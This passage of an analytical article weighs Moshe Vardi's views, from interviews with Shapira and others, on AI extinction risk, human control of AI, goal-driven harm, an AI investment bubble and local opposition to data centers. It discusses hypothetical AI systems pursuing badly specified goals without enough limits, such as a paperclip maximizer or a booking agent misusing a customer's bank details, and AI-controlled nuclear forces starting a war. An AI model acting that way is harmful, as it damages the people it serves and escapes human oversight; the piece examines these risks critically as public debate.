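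Vardi answered that people would not build a data center that accepted such an order. Governments reduced the danger of nuclear war by signing treaties and requiring two people to approve a launch, and he expects similar protections for AI. Shapira asked several times whether the machines would succeed if someone built the data center anyway. Vardi did not answer directly and said that too many conditions had to be met first.

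Vardi would not bet against human-level AI by 2050. If he gives it an even chance, he must believe that such AI, once it arrives, has less than a 2 percent chance of killing everyone by then, or the total risk would not stay under 1 percent. If Shapira thinks its arrival is 90 percent likely, he must put the chance that it then kills everyone at about 56 percent to reach his own total. On these assumptions, they disagree mostly about whether people would keep such machines under control.

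Vardi's 1 percent estimate of the risk of extinction needs more support than he gave it, and it is hard to reconcile with his other views. He says that humans have not been a wise species, that AI companies are unregulated and that society has no say in where the technology goes. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect, because governments control those weapons and the scarce materials they require, while private companies build AI and software is easy to copy. Shapira gave reasons to think that extinction is possible, but little to support his estimate that it is as likely as not, and safeguards could stop the process at several points.

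### Whether AI needs wants of its own to do harm

Vardi's other reason for doubting extinction is that AI has no desires, and he said that most human misery comes from people acting on theirs. AI researchers traditionally describe an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions, and he told Shapira that today's "AI agents" are not agents in that sense. They look for the best flights because a person told them to. He said he had not seen an AI decide that it wants to be rich and is willing to take someone's money.

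Vardi was less sure soon after ChatGPT appeared. When Steffen asked where AI was heading, Vardi wondered whether a very intelligent machine would wait for instructions or develop motivations of its own. "We don't know," he said, and gave this as a reason to slow down. He did not explain to Shapira why he had since become more certain.

A system can cause harm without having desires if it has a goal, the ability to act, and too few limits on how it pursues the goal. As Vardi pointed out, Bostrom's machine makes paperclips because someone built it to. A flight-booking agent with a poorly worded instruction and a customer's bank details could also do damage. Corporations have no feelings, yet Vardi considers them dangerous because they pursue profit so effectively.

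Vardi makes the same point with his own accident scenarios. He expects a "Hindenburg moment", named after the airship that burned in 1937, in which people rely on AI for something important and it fails. AI might write faulty software for a nuclear reactor, or a malfunction might bring down many aircraft at once. He said during the interview that he was revising his beliefs. He had always thought of doom as AI choosing to destroy humanity, but he now also imagined the United States and China putting nuclear forces under AI control and then setting off a war, with AI as "the means".

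That is a more convincing position than his claim about wants. If AI lacks desires, it is less likely to attack people unprompted, but it can still follow a bad order, pursue a badly chosen goal or break down. Regulation and liability could reduce those dangers.

### The bubble and the backlash

Vardi added two concerns in his October 2026 interview with Blizovsky. He said AI companies were spending enormous sums without showing that they would earn enough to justify them. He fears a bubble and thinks its collapse could seriously damage the economy. He also said that he was not a business expert and relied partly on the financial press.

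Vardi thinks AI can be both a bubble and a technological revolution. He cited Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The dot-com crash ruined many investors, but the internet went on to change commerce and daily life, and Vardi expects AI to have a much greater effect. A crash would strengthen his 2025 case for university research, since companies short of money tend to cut their longest-term work.

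His other new subject was data centers. In March he had spoken to Shapira about growing public resentment of AI. By October, he told Blizovsky, that resentment was focused on data centers, and residents across the American political spectrum were opposing them in or near their towns. The promised benefits of AI are general and mostly in the future, while a new data center affects its neighbors now. Vardi connected their opposition to the energy AI uses, its cost and its effect on the environment, and he thought developers could build more economical models.

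He would accept some of those costs for the right purpose. If companies wanted to cure cancer, he said, he would vote for it "with twenty fingers". He objects that they choose their goals for profit and then promise that everyone will benefit. Residents who oppose data centers gain some influence over where companies build, but none over what companies use the buildings for, the decision Vardi most wants the public to share.
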